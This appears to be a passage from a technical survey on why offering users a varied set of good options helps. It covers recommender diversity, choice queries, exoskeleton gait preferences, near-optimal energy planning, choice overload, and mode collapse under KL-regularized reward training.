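A set of options is worth more than its best member only if different users, or one user in different moods, would choose different members. Ashkan, Kveton and colleagues (2014), in *DUM*, give the example of a user who wants either an action film or a comedy, depending on a mood that the system can't observe. The system has two action films, *Inception* with a utility of 0.8 and *Spider-Man 2* with 0.7, and two comedies, *Grown Ups 2* with 0.5 and *The Sweep* with 0.2. The best list is *Inception* and *Grown Ups 2*. If both moods are equally likely, it is worth 0.65, compared with 0.4 for the two action films. If the system also has an Indiana Jones film that counts as both action and comedy and has a utility of 0.9, that film is the best choice in either mood. The best list then contains nothing else, even though the system still doesn't know the user's mood.

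DUM stands for diversity-weighted utility maximisation. It orders the items to maximise

$$\sum_k \big[f(A_k)-f(A_{k-1})\big]\,w(a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the item in position k, $w(a_k)$ is its utility, $A_k$ is the set of the first k items, and f measures the variety of a set. If f counts the genres covered, the sum includes each film's utility once for every genre it adds. The solution is to sort the films from highest to lowest utility, go down the list, and keep each film that covers a new genre. Ashkan and colleagues point out that dividing the sum by the total number of genres gives the expected utility of the user's choice, where the probability of choosing each film is the share of all genres that it adds. With this f, DUM therefore maximises set value for a user who is equally likely to want any genre.

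Ashkan and colleagues compared DUM with an older method that adds a weighted score for variety to each film's utility. In 200 tasks, online workers chose one of eight genres and then looked for a matching film in lists of equal length. They found one in 84.0% of DUM's lists and in 70.5% of the lists from the best of three settings of the older method. They judged the matching film a good recommendation in 77.0% of cases for DUM and 64.5% for the older method. DUM is designed to cover every genre with a popular film, so the workers' task suits it very well. The result doesn't show that people would prefer its lists when choosing something to watch.

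### How much variety is best

One film per genre is enough if the system knows which film fans of that genre will like best, such as the best action film for an action fan. If it doesn't know, a second action film might suit the fan better than the first, but including it takes a place on the list that could go to a film from another genre.

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) model this competition in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*. Each user wants exactly one type of item, which is type t with probability $p_t$, and items of other types are worth nothing to that user. Items of the right type have random values, and the system can use the distribution of these values but not the value of any particular item. The system shows n items, and the user consumes only the best k of them, so the system chooses the n items that maximize the expected total value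 of those k.

Their example comes from Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, who was concerned that a recommender built for accuracy might show only romances to someone who watches romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. Peng and colleagues give the films in the right genre exponentially distributed values, which means that most are modest and a few are very good. If the average value is 1, the expected value of the best of a films is

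$$H_a=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1a$$

Suppose the list has ten slots and the user watches one film. Seven romances and three action films are worth

$$0.7\,H_7+0.3\,H_3\approx0.7\times2.593+0.3\times1.833\approx2.37$$

Ten romances are worth $0.7\,H_{10}\approx0.7\times2.929\approx2.05$. The mixed list is worth more because each extra film of the same genre adds less than the one before. The seventh romance adds 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1, and the third action film also adds 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. An eighth romance would add less than 0.09, so swapping the third action film for it would lower the list's value. The best list has the same proportions as the user's viewing, which is the standard Steck had proposed.

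The result reverses if the user watches everything on the list. Each romance then adds 0.7 and each action film adds 0.3, however many there are, so ten romances are worth 7 and the mixed list is worth 5.8. Peng and colleagues conclude that accuracy and variety seem to conflict partly because common measures of accuracy add up the value of everything shown, as if the user consumed it all.

The best list changes quite suddenly between these two extremes. In this example, a list of seven romances and three action films is still the best for a user who watches two or three films. For a user who watches four, the best list has nine romances and one action film, and for a user who watches five it has only romances.

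The right amount of variety also depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how often exceptionally good items occur. Peng and colleagues prove that, for the distributions they study, the best share for each type on a very long list is proportional to $p_t^{\gamma}$, where γ is unrelated to the discount factor. The shares are equal at γ = 0 and match the probabilities at γ = 1, and the most likely type fills nearly the whole list when γ is large. The table applies their result to the 70/30 viewer, who watches one film. Its last column gives the best division of ten slots, calculated directly from the same model.

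| Value of a film in the right genre | γ | Shares on a very long list | Best ten films |
|---|---|---|---|
| liked with a 40% chance, otherwise worthless | 0 | 50% / 50% | 6 + 4 |
| anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 60% / 40% | 6 + 4 |
| exponential | 1 | 70% / 30% | 7 + 3 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2 | 84% / 16% | 9 + 1 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 11 | over 99.9% / under 0.1% | 10 + 0 |

In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a value exceeds x is proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. When α is small, the tail is heavy, meaning a few items are worth far more than the rest.

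If values have an upper limit, a few romances will probably include one close to it. More romances can improve on that one only slightly, so the next slot should go to an action film. If values have a heavy tail, the next romance might be many times better than any already listed, so the system should keep adding romances, the likelier genre. When α is 1.1, a list of ten films should be all romances.

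The best short list can also contain only one type. Suppose that a user wants comedy with probability 0.9 and action with probability 0.1, and has a 40% chance of liking any given film in the genre they want. The first five slots should go to comedies and the sixth to an action film, since by then a user who wants comedy will very probably have found one they like.

A rarely wanted type of item can still deserve a lot of space if individual tastes within it are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues suggest this is why supermarkets give more room to ice cream than to milk, although more customers buy milk. Almost any milk will satisfy someone who wants milk, but people are particular about ice cream. If each item of a type satisfies those who want that type with probability q, the type's share of a very long optimal list is proportional to $1/\log\frac{1}{1-q}$. With q at 0.9 for milk and 0.2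 for ice cream, the shop should stock about ten times as many ice creams as milks, however popular milk is.

Peng and colleagues describe their model as deliberately simple. Most of its results are for very long lists, and it assumes that each user wants only one type of item and that nobody enjoys variety for its own sake. They leave out that enjoyment to show that variety can be valuable even without it. They also warn against concluding that a uniform list is desirable whenever users consume everything, since there may be other reasons for variety, such as fairness.

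Under the model, the decision to keep another gait for the walking robot should depend on how likely the owner is to want that kind of gait, and on how much another gait of a kind already on offer could still improve on the best one.

### A good set is also a good question

Offering a set can also help the system learn the user's reward, because the user's pick is evidence about it. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, summarise their proof that, under certain assumptions, the best set of k options to recommend is also the most informative choice question with k options. Under those assumptions, the system doesn't have to trade off how useful a set is to the user against how much it learns from their choice.

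"Informative" has a precise meaning here. The system shows S, the user picks an option, and the system updates its probabilities. It then recommends the single option with the highest expected utility, which may come from anywhere in the catalogue. The value of S as a question is the expected utility of that final recommendation:

$$Q(S)=\sum_{x\in S}P(\text{user picks }x)\;\max_{y}\,EU(y\mid\text{user picks }x)$$

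The proof has three steps:

1. For any set, $Q(S)\ge V(S)$. After the user picks an option, the system could simply recommend that option, which would give V(S). Searching the whole catalogue can't give a lower expected utility.
2. Replace each option in S with the one the system would recommend if the user picked it, and call the result T(S). Then $V(T(S))\ge Q(S)$. When the system asks S as a question, the user ends up with one particular member of T(S). A user who could choose freely from T(S) would get that member or something better.
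3. Let S\* be the set of k options with the highest set value. For any other set S of that size, $Q(S)\le V(T(S))\le V(S^*)\le Q(S^*)$. No question with k options is therefore worth more than S\*.

Suppose the system asks the user to choose between B and C from the first example. If the user picks B, the system learns that they are of type 1 and recommends A. If the user picks C, they are of type 2 and the system recommends C. The pair is therefore worth 9.6 as a question but only 9.3 as a set to choose from. Replacing B with A gives A and C, a pair worth 9.6 in both roles. The converse of the theorem is false, because B and C are as informative as any pair but aren't the best pair to offer.

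The proof assumes that the system's probabilities are a fair summary of its information, that the user always picks their favourite from the set, and that the system asks only one question before the final recommendation. The theorem doesn't rule out that, in a longer series of questions, a set that is less useful now could lead to better questions later.

Researchers now use the result to choose which questions to ask. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) proves that, with error-free answers, the pair with the highest expected maximum is also the most valuable comparison to ask about. It recommends choosing pairs this way because the expected maximum is much easier to compute than the value of the information itself. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extend the rule to questions with more than two options. They prove that,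 under certain regularity conditions, the expected shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero faster than 1/n as the number of questions n grows. They also show that with a popular alternative rule, the shortfall may never reach zero. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) describes the expected-maximum rule as commonly used and builds on it. All this work uses the set to find one best option, whereas training objectives built on the same expected maximum can keep several options for the user at the end.

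### When users pick the wrong option

If users never make mistakes, adding an option to a set can't lower the set's value, because they can ignore the new option. But real users sometimes pick an option they like less than another in the set. Viappiani and Boutilier examine two kinds of error.

In one model of user choice, the user picks each inferior option with the same small probability. Each extra option then gives the user another chance to choose wrongly, so a larger set can be worth less than a smaller one. The theorem still holds if the system may show fewer than k options, because the best set of at most k options is still the best question with at most k options.

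In the other, users follow the Bradley-Terry model, extended to more than two options, so they mostly confuse options of similar utility. With β as the consistency of their answers, as in B-Pref's simulated teacher, errors reduce the value of a set of k options by at most

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{\beta}\,W\!\left(\frac{k-1}{e}\right)$$

W is the Lambert function, defined by $W(z)\,e^{W(z)}=z$. At β = 1, the limit is about 0.28 for two options, 0.46 for three and 1.1 for ten. It stays low because serious mistakes are rare and common mistakes lose little value. Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with β = 3. Users choosing between options worth 1 and 0.99 pick the worse one almost half the time, but lose only 0.005 on average. With options worth 1 and 0, they err about 5% of the time and lose 0.047 on average. Of the three pairs, options worth 0.66 and 0.33 produce the largest average loss,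 0.089, because users pick the worse one fairly often and lose a significant amount when they do.

With errors of this kind, the best set to recommend may no longer be the best question, but its value is still within $\Delta_k$ of the best question's. In one example with very unreliable answers, the best pair to recommend differed from the best pair to ask about, and the gap in value was 0.015, far below the limit of 0.279.

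Errors also make near-duplicates harmful. If users choose among A, B and C in this way with β = 1, the pair A and C is worth 9.59. Adding B reduces this to 9.48, because type 1 users often take B when they would have been slightly happier with A. A designer therefore has a reason to leave B out, even ignoring the time users spend looking at it.

### Choosing the set

Finding the best set exactly is slow. With 500 options there are about 21 million possible sets of three, and Price and Messinger proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. But the two fast approximations they tested came very close to the best set and did better than taking the same number of individually best options.

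A *greedy* method starts with the option that has the highest expected utility and repeatedly adds whichever option raises the set's value most. With A, B and C, it picks A first, then C, which adds 2.8, rather than B, which adds nothing. Starting with the best single option is safe enough because later picks make up for what it lacks.

The method works well because set value is *submodular*, meaning that an option never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. For each type of user, a new option adds the amount by which it beats the best option already in the set, or nothing if it doesn't beat it. Enlarging the set never lowers the value of the best option, so it never increases the amount a new option adds.

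Suppose the best set has k options. Adding all of them to the current selection would close the whole gap between its value and that of the best set. Because gains shrink as a selection grows, the amounts these k options would add separately must sum to at least the gap. At least one of them would therefore close a kth of it, and the greedy method picks an option that does at least as well. If utilities are never negative, the method is guaranteed to reach at least this share of the best possible value after k picks:

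$$1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k$$

The method guarantees at least 75% of the best set's value for two options, and never less than about 63% for any number of options. On the four laptops, it starts with a moderate one, adds an extreme one, and reaches 0.8 out of a possible 1.0. Users' errors weaken the guarantee. With Bradley-Terry errors, set value is no longer submodular, but a system can choose the set as though users made no mistakes and lose at most a further $\Delta_k$ in value.

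Another method repeats the replacement step from the theorem's proof. The system starts with any set, replaces each option with the one it would recommend if the user picked that option, and repeats until the set stops changing. If users choose without error, neither the set's value as a recommendation nor its value as a question can fall, though the process may end with a set that isn't the best. Viappiani and Boutilier timed these methods on a catalogue of 506 products. An exact search took two weeks to find the most informative question and two days to find the best set to recommend. The greedy method took 0.93 seconds and the replacement method 0.05 seconds.

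## When do people gain from choosing among good options?

How much people's preferences differ depends on the task. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) asked ten people to compare simulated behaviour in two tasks. The ten agreed closely on how a car should drive but fell into four groups on how a robot should throw a ball.

### Ten users, two tasks

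Each question showed a user two versions of the behaviour, and the user picked one. Bıyık and Sadigh assumed that every user scores a stretch of behaviour ξ by adding up four measured features, each with its own weight:

$$R(\xi)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,\phi_i(\xi)$$

For the car, the features φ covered lane keeping, speed, straight heading and collision avoidance. For the throwing robot, they covered the throw's length and maximum height, the number of flips and the distance to the nearest basket. The program estimated each user's weights from the answers to 150 questions.

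Eight of the ten users had nearly the same weights for driving. Of the other two, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other treated some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. According to the formula for set value, offering a second driving style for these two would add value. A designer could still reasonably refuse to offer it, because the people in the other car have no say in the choice.

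The throwing task had a green basket and a red one, and the users ranked the outcomes like this:

| Group | Preference |
|---|---|
| 1 | green basket, then red, then a miss |
| 2 (three users) | red basket first |
| 3 | green basket, then a long throw that misses, then red |
| 4 | like group 1, but with much less certain weights |

Users in group 3 ranked the long miss above a ball in the red basket because the miss was at least an attempt at the green basket. Users in group 4 weren't sure how to judge a ball that dropped between the baskets.

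A robot can serve all four groups with fewer than four throws. Seven of the ten users liked the green basket best, so a robot with only one throw should aim there. Adding a throw into the red basket gives the other three their favourite. A long throw that misses would then add nothing, since everyone in group 3 would take the green basket instead.

Bıyık and Sadigh found that about 100 questions were enough for reasonable convergence on this task. A user who watched one throw into each basket could have settled the main question, which basket to aim for, with a single pick, but that pick would not have settled their preferences about height and flips.

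Ten people are too few to show how common each taste is. The driving task also gave people little opportunity to show different tastes. Bıyık and Sadigh describe it as mainly a model of natural driving. When they generated driving from the learned weights, they fixed the car's speed and let the program choose only the steering, although passengers who agree about collisions might disagree about how fast to take a bend.

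### One best gait, or a map of acceptable ones

A lower-body exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. The company Wandercraft built one called the Atalante for people with paralysed legs. It has 12 powered joints and can walk without crutches. Researchers have to ask wearers which gaits feel comfortable. They can't tune the Atalante by measuring how much energy the wearer spends, as they do with some other walking aids, because the wearer doesn't need to make any effort.

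*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) reports the first use of preference learning to tune this kind of walking. Its method could handle only one or two gait settings at a time. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the search to six settings: the length, duration, width and height of a step, and how far the pelvis rolls and pitches.

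Before each trial, the program draws a random line in the space of all six settings, passing through the best gait found so far. It also randomly picks a utility function that fits the wearer's answers reasonably well. The wearer tries the gait that scores highest under that function among those on the line and those already in the data. The wearer then says whether it was better than the previous gait and can suggest a change, such as a longer step.

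Six able-bodied volunteers, none of whom had worn an exoskeleton before, each did 30 trials. Without announcing it, the researchers then had each volunteer compare the predicted best gait with four random ones. Three of the six settings are enough to show how much the results differed:

| Wearer | Step length (cm) | Step duration (s) | Pelvis pitch (degrees) | Predicted best gait won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
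| 1 | 8.4 | 0.94 | 10.9 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 1.04 | 12.4 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 0.92 | 11.4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 0.99 | 12.7 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 1.05 | 13.2 | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 17.7 | 1.11 | 13.5 | 4 of 4 |

The volunteers preferred the predicted best gait in 20 of 24 comparisons. The program could choose step lengths from 8 to 18 centimetres, and the six it chose span almost that whole range. A designer couldn't have guessed them from body size, since the tallest volunteer got the shortest step.

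Tucker and colleagues also looked for a formula that would explain the preferences. One candidate gives higher scores to gaits close to *static stability*, in which the body's weight stays over the feet on the ground. Another gives higher scores to *dynamic stability*, in which the walker relies more on momentum and where the next foot lands. The static formula predicted all of wearer 5's preferences and half of wearer 1's. The dynamic formula predicted all of wearer 1's and an eighth of wearer 5's. Tucker and colleagues write that the dynamic formula captures the preferences of five of the six wearers, but by their own figures it predicted only 50% of wearer 3's and 37.5% of wearer 6's, no better than guessing. A broader formula with fitted weights did better on those two. Tucker and colleagues conclude that probably no single measure fits everyone, and that designers should generate a variety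 of gaits.

That conclusion concerns a library of gaits for many wearers. Each volunteer still ended with one gait, and because it was compared with random gaits, the comparisons can't show whether a second good gait would have been useful. Wearer 4, who rejected the predicted best gait three times out of four, was the most likely to have gained from a short list of good gaits.

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, gave up the search for a best gait and tried to learn how much each wearer likes every gait that is safe and bearable. The name stands for region of interest active learning. After each trial, the wearer labels the gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and may also compare it with the one before. "Very bad" means so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it. The program keeps a gait a as a candidate if

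$$\hat f(a)+\lambda\,\hat\sigma(a)>b_1$$

Here $\hat f(a)$ is the gait's estimated utility, $\hat\sigma(a)$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $b_1$ is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad". With a positive λ, as in the experiments on people, a gait can remain a candidate even if its estimated utility is below $b_1$, provided the estimate is uncertain enough. From a random selection of candidates, the program tests the gait whose label and comparison should reveal most about the whole utility function. The search for a best gait concentrates its trials on gaits with high utility, whereas ROIAL spreads its trials out and learns less detail about those gaits.

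Three able-bodied people each tried 40 of the 1,750 gaits possible with four settings. All three strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or the least pelvis pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The two experienced users' answers depended most on pelvis roll and step duration, while the newcomer's depended most on pelvis pitch. A designer could therefore set a minimum for roll and pitch and let the wearer choose step length and duration.

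The maps are rough. Li and colleagues checked the predictions on the last ten trials, and most predicted labels were within one category of the wearer's own. This test is lenient because, with four categories, a program that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every answer except "very bad". The region that ROIAL maps also includes gaits the wearer merely dislikes, so a list of gaits to offer should come from its "good" part.

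Both studies show that wearers' preferences differ, but neither let anyone choose from a set of good gaits. Both used able-bodied volunteers, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences.

### Searching for different plans within a cost margin

Public planners have worked with sets of near-optimal options for much longer. In the late 1970s E. Downey Brill, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that a planning model always leaves out something important, so a plan that looks inferior in the model may be the best one in reality. This is true even of models with several objectives, because people usually care about at least one objective that the model omits.

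Brill's remedy became known as *modelling to generate alternatives*. According to *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, which applied it to land use in 1982, a model often has many solutions that score almost the same but call for very different decisions. Some may be much better on issues the model omits. A planner should therefore use the model to find a few plans that score well and differ as much as possible, then let people judge them.

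Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, describe a recent version for energy systems:

1. The program finds the cheapest plan that meets demand and records its cost, $\text{cost}_0$.
2. The planner sets a margin s, and every later plan must cost at most 1 + s times as much.
3. The program puts a penalty on whatever the earlier plans built, such as wind farms in a particular region. It then looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty.
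4. The program adds penalties for the new plan's choices and searches again.

In its simplest form, the third step solves

$$\min_x\ \sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,x_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \text{cost}(x)\le(1+s)\,\text{cost}_0$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the capacity of technology i built at place j, $w_{ij}$ is its penalty, and further constraints keep the system physically workable. Cost no longer appears in the quantity to be minimised. As long as a plan stays within the margin, the program has no reason to make it cheaper.

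Suppose a town needs 100 units of capacity, with wind costing 1 per unit and solar 1.2. The cheapest plan is all wind and costs 100. With a margin of 10%, the program penalises wind and replaces as much of it with solar as it can afford, which gives 50 units of each at a cost of 110. With a margin of 5%, it can replace only 25 units, so the margin determines how different the alternatives can be. A percentage margin is more reliable here than in PB², the training method of Driss and colleagues, because a learned reward contains an arbitrary constant and a construction bill does not.

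In *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) used margins of 10% and 5% to find different arrangements of sewage plants and the pipes between them. Lombardi and Pfenninger used 10% for a carbon-neutral Portuguese energy system and generated 260 designs. The basic search produced 80 of these, and the other 180 came from searches that also maximized or minimized one of nine items, such as offshore wind or battery storage.

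Even 260 designs can miss what people want, because no computer can list every workable plan for a large system and the modellers have to decide which differences to look for. Lombardi and Pfenninger propose that people first pick favourites from the initial designs. The program then identifies how those favourites differ from the average and searches for more designs like them. In a test, the share of designs scoring within 25% of the best compromise rose from about 1% to about 18%. But the researchers used five assumed preferences, such as a dislike of imports, in place of people's choices, and scored the designs by the same five preferences. Like a test with a simulated teacher, this test shows that a method can find what its designers specified, but real residents may want something else.

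Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, tested the central claim in an experiment and report evidence that people working with a model make better decisions when they see a few different alternatives than when they see a set of similar ones. The similar set represents what a planner gets from the usual practice of varying the model's inputs slightly. The comparison is valuable because both groups had a choice and only the variety differed.

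### What residents of an Arctic town chose

Longyearbyen, on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, is too far from the mainland for a power cable. It has closed its coal plant and now runs on diesel. In March 2024, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues asked 126 people there, about 5% of the population, to design a replacement (*Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, 2025).

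The researchers had computed 56,050 workable designs costing up to 125% more than the cheapest. Each participant explored them by moving five sliders, for investment in wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. After every move, the program adjusted the limits of the other sliders so that only workable systems remained, and it updated figures for cost, emissions and other effects. A mark on each slider showed the cheapest design. Most people spent 5 to 20 minutes on this in a public place, with a researcher nearby to answer questions.

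Hardly anyone stayed close to the cheapest design. The median choice cost 91% more and the mean 81% more. The cheapest system left out solar power and hydrogen storage, but most participants invested considerable sums in both. On wind and imported fuels, the median choice was fairly close to the cheapest design. Afterwards, participants named the effects that had mattered most to them:

| Priority | Share of participants |
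|---|---|
| Emissions | 69% |
| Vulnerability of supply | 49% |
| Electricity price | 47% |
| Visual impact | 25% |
| Total system cost | 25% |
| Heat price | 21% |
| Land use | 16% |

More than half named at least three. People who prioritized an effect generally did better on it than those who didn't, except for heat price. This suggests that people understood the sliders well enough to pursue what they cared about.

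When the researchers asked the same people directly how much extra cost they would accept, the answers were very different, with a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. Vågerö and colleagues think that some participants may not have understood the cost, and that others may have expected the Norwegian government, which already subsidises the town heavily, to pay. The program may also have contributed because it calculated electricity prices with the main investments held fixed, so electricity could still look cheap on the screen when the town overspent on turbines and storage.

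Whether the wide margin helped residents depends on which explanation is right. If they do value low emissions at that price, a margin of 10% would have excluded most of the designs they wanted. If they misread the cost, the wide margin mainly gave them more chances to choose a design they wouldn't knowingly pay for. Vågerö and colleagues suggest showing each person the cost as their own energy bill, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.

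Everyone also started from the same arbitrary slider positions, which could have biased all the answers in the same direction. The study had no comparison group that saw only the cheapest plan or a few designs, so it can't measure what people gained from having so much choice. It does show that a cost-minimising model left out concerns that residents readily named. The sliders left out some too, since participants asked for coal, nuclear power and lower consumption but couldn't select them.

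### Does a larger choice put people off?

Iyengar and Lepper (2000), in *When Choice Is Demotivating*, reported the best-known evidence that choice can do harm. At a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop, they offered either 24 jams or 6. The large display drew 60% of passing shoppers, compared with 40% for the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the small one. Counting everyone who walked past, about 2% bought jam after the large display and 12% after the small one.

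Later experiments often failed to find this effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of a larger set was almost exactly zero, but results varied widely, from harm to benefit. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results and found that larger sets cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the decision itself is difficult (under time pressure, for example), when people don't know what they want, and when they mainly want to get the choice over with.

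The third condition complicates the case for offering a varied set. A system has most reason to offer options when it doesn't know the user's preferences, but the user may be unsure of them too. A student who hasn't thought about whether she wants a furnished room can learn something from seeing both kinds, but a page of 24 rooms may leave her worse off than a page of four.

None of this is an argument for offering only one option. Iyengar and Lepper's smaller display still had six jams, and most of the experiments compared a modest set with a large one. What the evidence supports is an upper limit that depends on the effort of looking. If examining another option costs the user an amount c, a designer should add option x to the set S only if

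$$V(S\cup\{x\})-V(S)>c$$

In the film model of Peng and colleagues, with exponentially distributed values, the a-th film of the right genre adds 1/a of an average film's value. If the effort of looking at a film cancels out a fiftieth of that value, the list can grow to nearly 50. If it cancels out a fifth, the list should stop at four, because the fifth film would add only enough to offset the effort of looking at it. These limits are somewhat too strict, since users can stop looking when they find something they like.

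Film titles take seconds to read, but Tucker and colleagues' volunteers needed about an hour to test 36 gaits, or about 100 seconds each, so a wearer should get a much shorter list than a film viewer. The sliders in Longyearbyen reduced the effort in another way, by letting people reach any of a vast number of designs one feature at a time. A button also let them start from the design with the lowest emissions or the lowest value of some other effect. How a designer arranges the options can therefore matter as much as how many there are.

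### Choosing an option and being satisfied with it

The jam experiment measured whether people bought anything. In another experiment, Iyengar and Lepper asked people to choose a chocolate from a selection of 6 or 30, taste it and rate it. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more but also found it more difficult and frustrating. They were less satisfied with their chocolate, at about 5.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.3 for those who chose from 6. People who were given a chocolate without choosing were the least satisfied.

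A designer would have picked the larger selection after asking people only whether they enjoyed choosing, but the smaller one after asking about the chocolate. Some measures do agree. Chernev and colleagues found that low satisfaction, regret, putting off a decision and switching to another option were equally good signs of overload. But most preference-learning systems record only which option a person takes from a set, which isn't one of those signs.

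The studies in this section measured different things. Bıyık and Sadigh recorded which options people chose. Vågerö and colleagues recorded the designs people submitted and their comments on the process. Some participants said they felt better informed, but none have lived with the energy system they designed. Li and colleagues came closest to measuring satisfaction, because their volunteers labelled each gait after walking in it.

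To find out whether having a choice leaves people better off, researchers have to give different people different sets of options and ask them about the result afterwards. The exoskeleton teams already have most of what they would need to do this. They could give half the wearers the predicted best gait, let the other half choose among three gaits from the "good" region, and ask everyone after a long walk how comfortable they were.

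## What does maximising one learned reward do to the variety of a language model's answers?

A chatbot user who wants a choice of answers can ask the same question several times, but this works only if the answers differ. After training on a learned reward, a language model often gives one or a few of the good answers nearly every time, which researchers call *mode collapse*. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

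The usual training objective partly explains why a language model's answers lose variety, because even a model that maximises it perfectly can give very similar answers. Raters' preference for familiar text and imperfections in real training runs can reduce variety further.

### The objective and its solution

Training starts from a *reference model*, normally a copy of the language model as it was before this stage. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to some prompt, and π(y) the probability that the model in training gives it. The usual objective is

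$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average learned reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. This penalty keeps the model's text coherent while it is trained for reward. Here β is the weight of the penalty, not the consistency of a rater's answers as in the Bradley-Terry formulas above.

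The model that maximises J multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

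The first term is the same for every π. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Maximising J therefore means matching π\* as closely as possible.

The arbitrary constant in a learned reward cancels when the probabilities are normalised, but the reward's scale matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

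GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this solution to work out how much variety a perfectly trained model would have. They compare the probabilities of two answers, so that Z drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(R_A-R_B)/\beta}$$

### Equal rewards and nearly equal ones

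If A and B have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio between them is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model gives A 9% of the time, B 1% and bad answers the other 90%. A and B have a reward of 1, and the bad answers have a reward of 0. With β = 0.05, the trained model almost never gives a bad answer. It gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. A user who asks five times now has a 41% chance of seeing B at least once, up from 5%. But A is still nine times as common as B, although the two are equally good, and if the reference ratio had been 1,000 to 1, almost nobody would see B.

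Small differences in reward matter much more. Suppose instead that the reference model gives A and B 5% each, and that their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. The bad answers, with a reward of 0, make up the other 90%. The solution then depends heavily on β:

| β | A (reward 1.0) | B (reward 0.9) | Bad answers (reward 0) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 10.6% | 77.7% | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 50.0% | 33.5% | 16.5% | 1.5 |
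| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.06% | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 11.9% | almost 0 | 7.4 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 148 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the value in the last row as commonly used. As β falls towards zero, the probability of every answer below the highest reward does too. If one answer has the highest reward, the model ends up giving only that answer. If several tie, they share the probability in the same proportions as in the reference model. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) call the single-answer limit a degenerate policy with no diversity.

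Bradley-Terry raters would pick A over B only about 52% of the time, but if the two answers start out equally likely, a model trained on that reward with β = 0.05 gives A more than seven times as often as B. Its choices between them then follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a consistency of 1/β, so the model behaves like a rater twenty times as consistent as the real ones.

A higher β preserves more of B's probability, but also more of the bad answers' probability. In the table, β = 0.1 is a reasonable compromise because the gap between the good answers is a tenth of the gap between good and bad. No value of β works well if the learned reward makes these two gaps equally large.

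If the less familiar answer has the higher reward, β also determines which of the two the model favours. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and another has 1.0, but the reference model gives the first about 6.7 times as often. The two are equally likely in the solution when

$$\beta=\frac{1.0-0.75}{\log 6.7}\approx0.13$$

Above this value of β the familiar answer dominates, and below it the better one does. In the researchers' simulation, the switch happened as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. So two answers are about equally likely only near one value of β, which will differ for other pairs.

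GX-Chen and colleagues show that swapping the two models in the KL divergence leads to a different solution with the same weakness. Some researchers had hoped the swap would preserve variety, since that version has a reputation for covering many answers. But answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, and a weak penalty still concentrates the probability on the answers with the highest reward.

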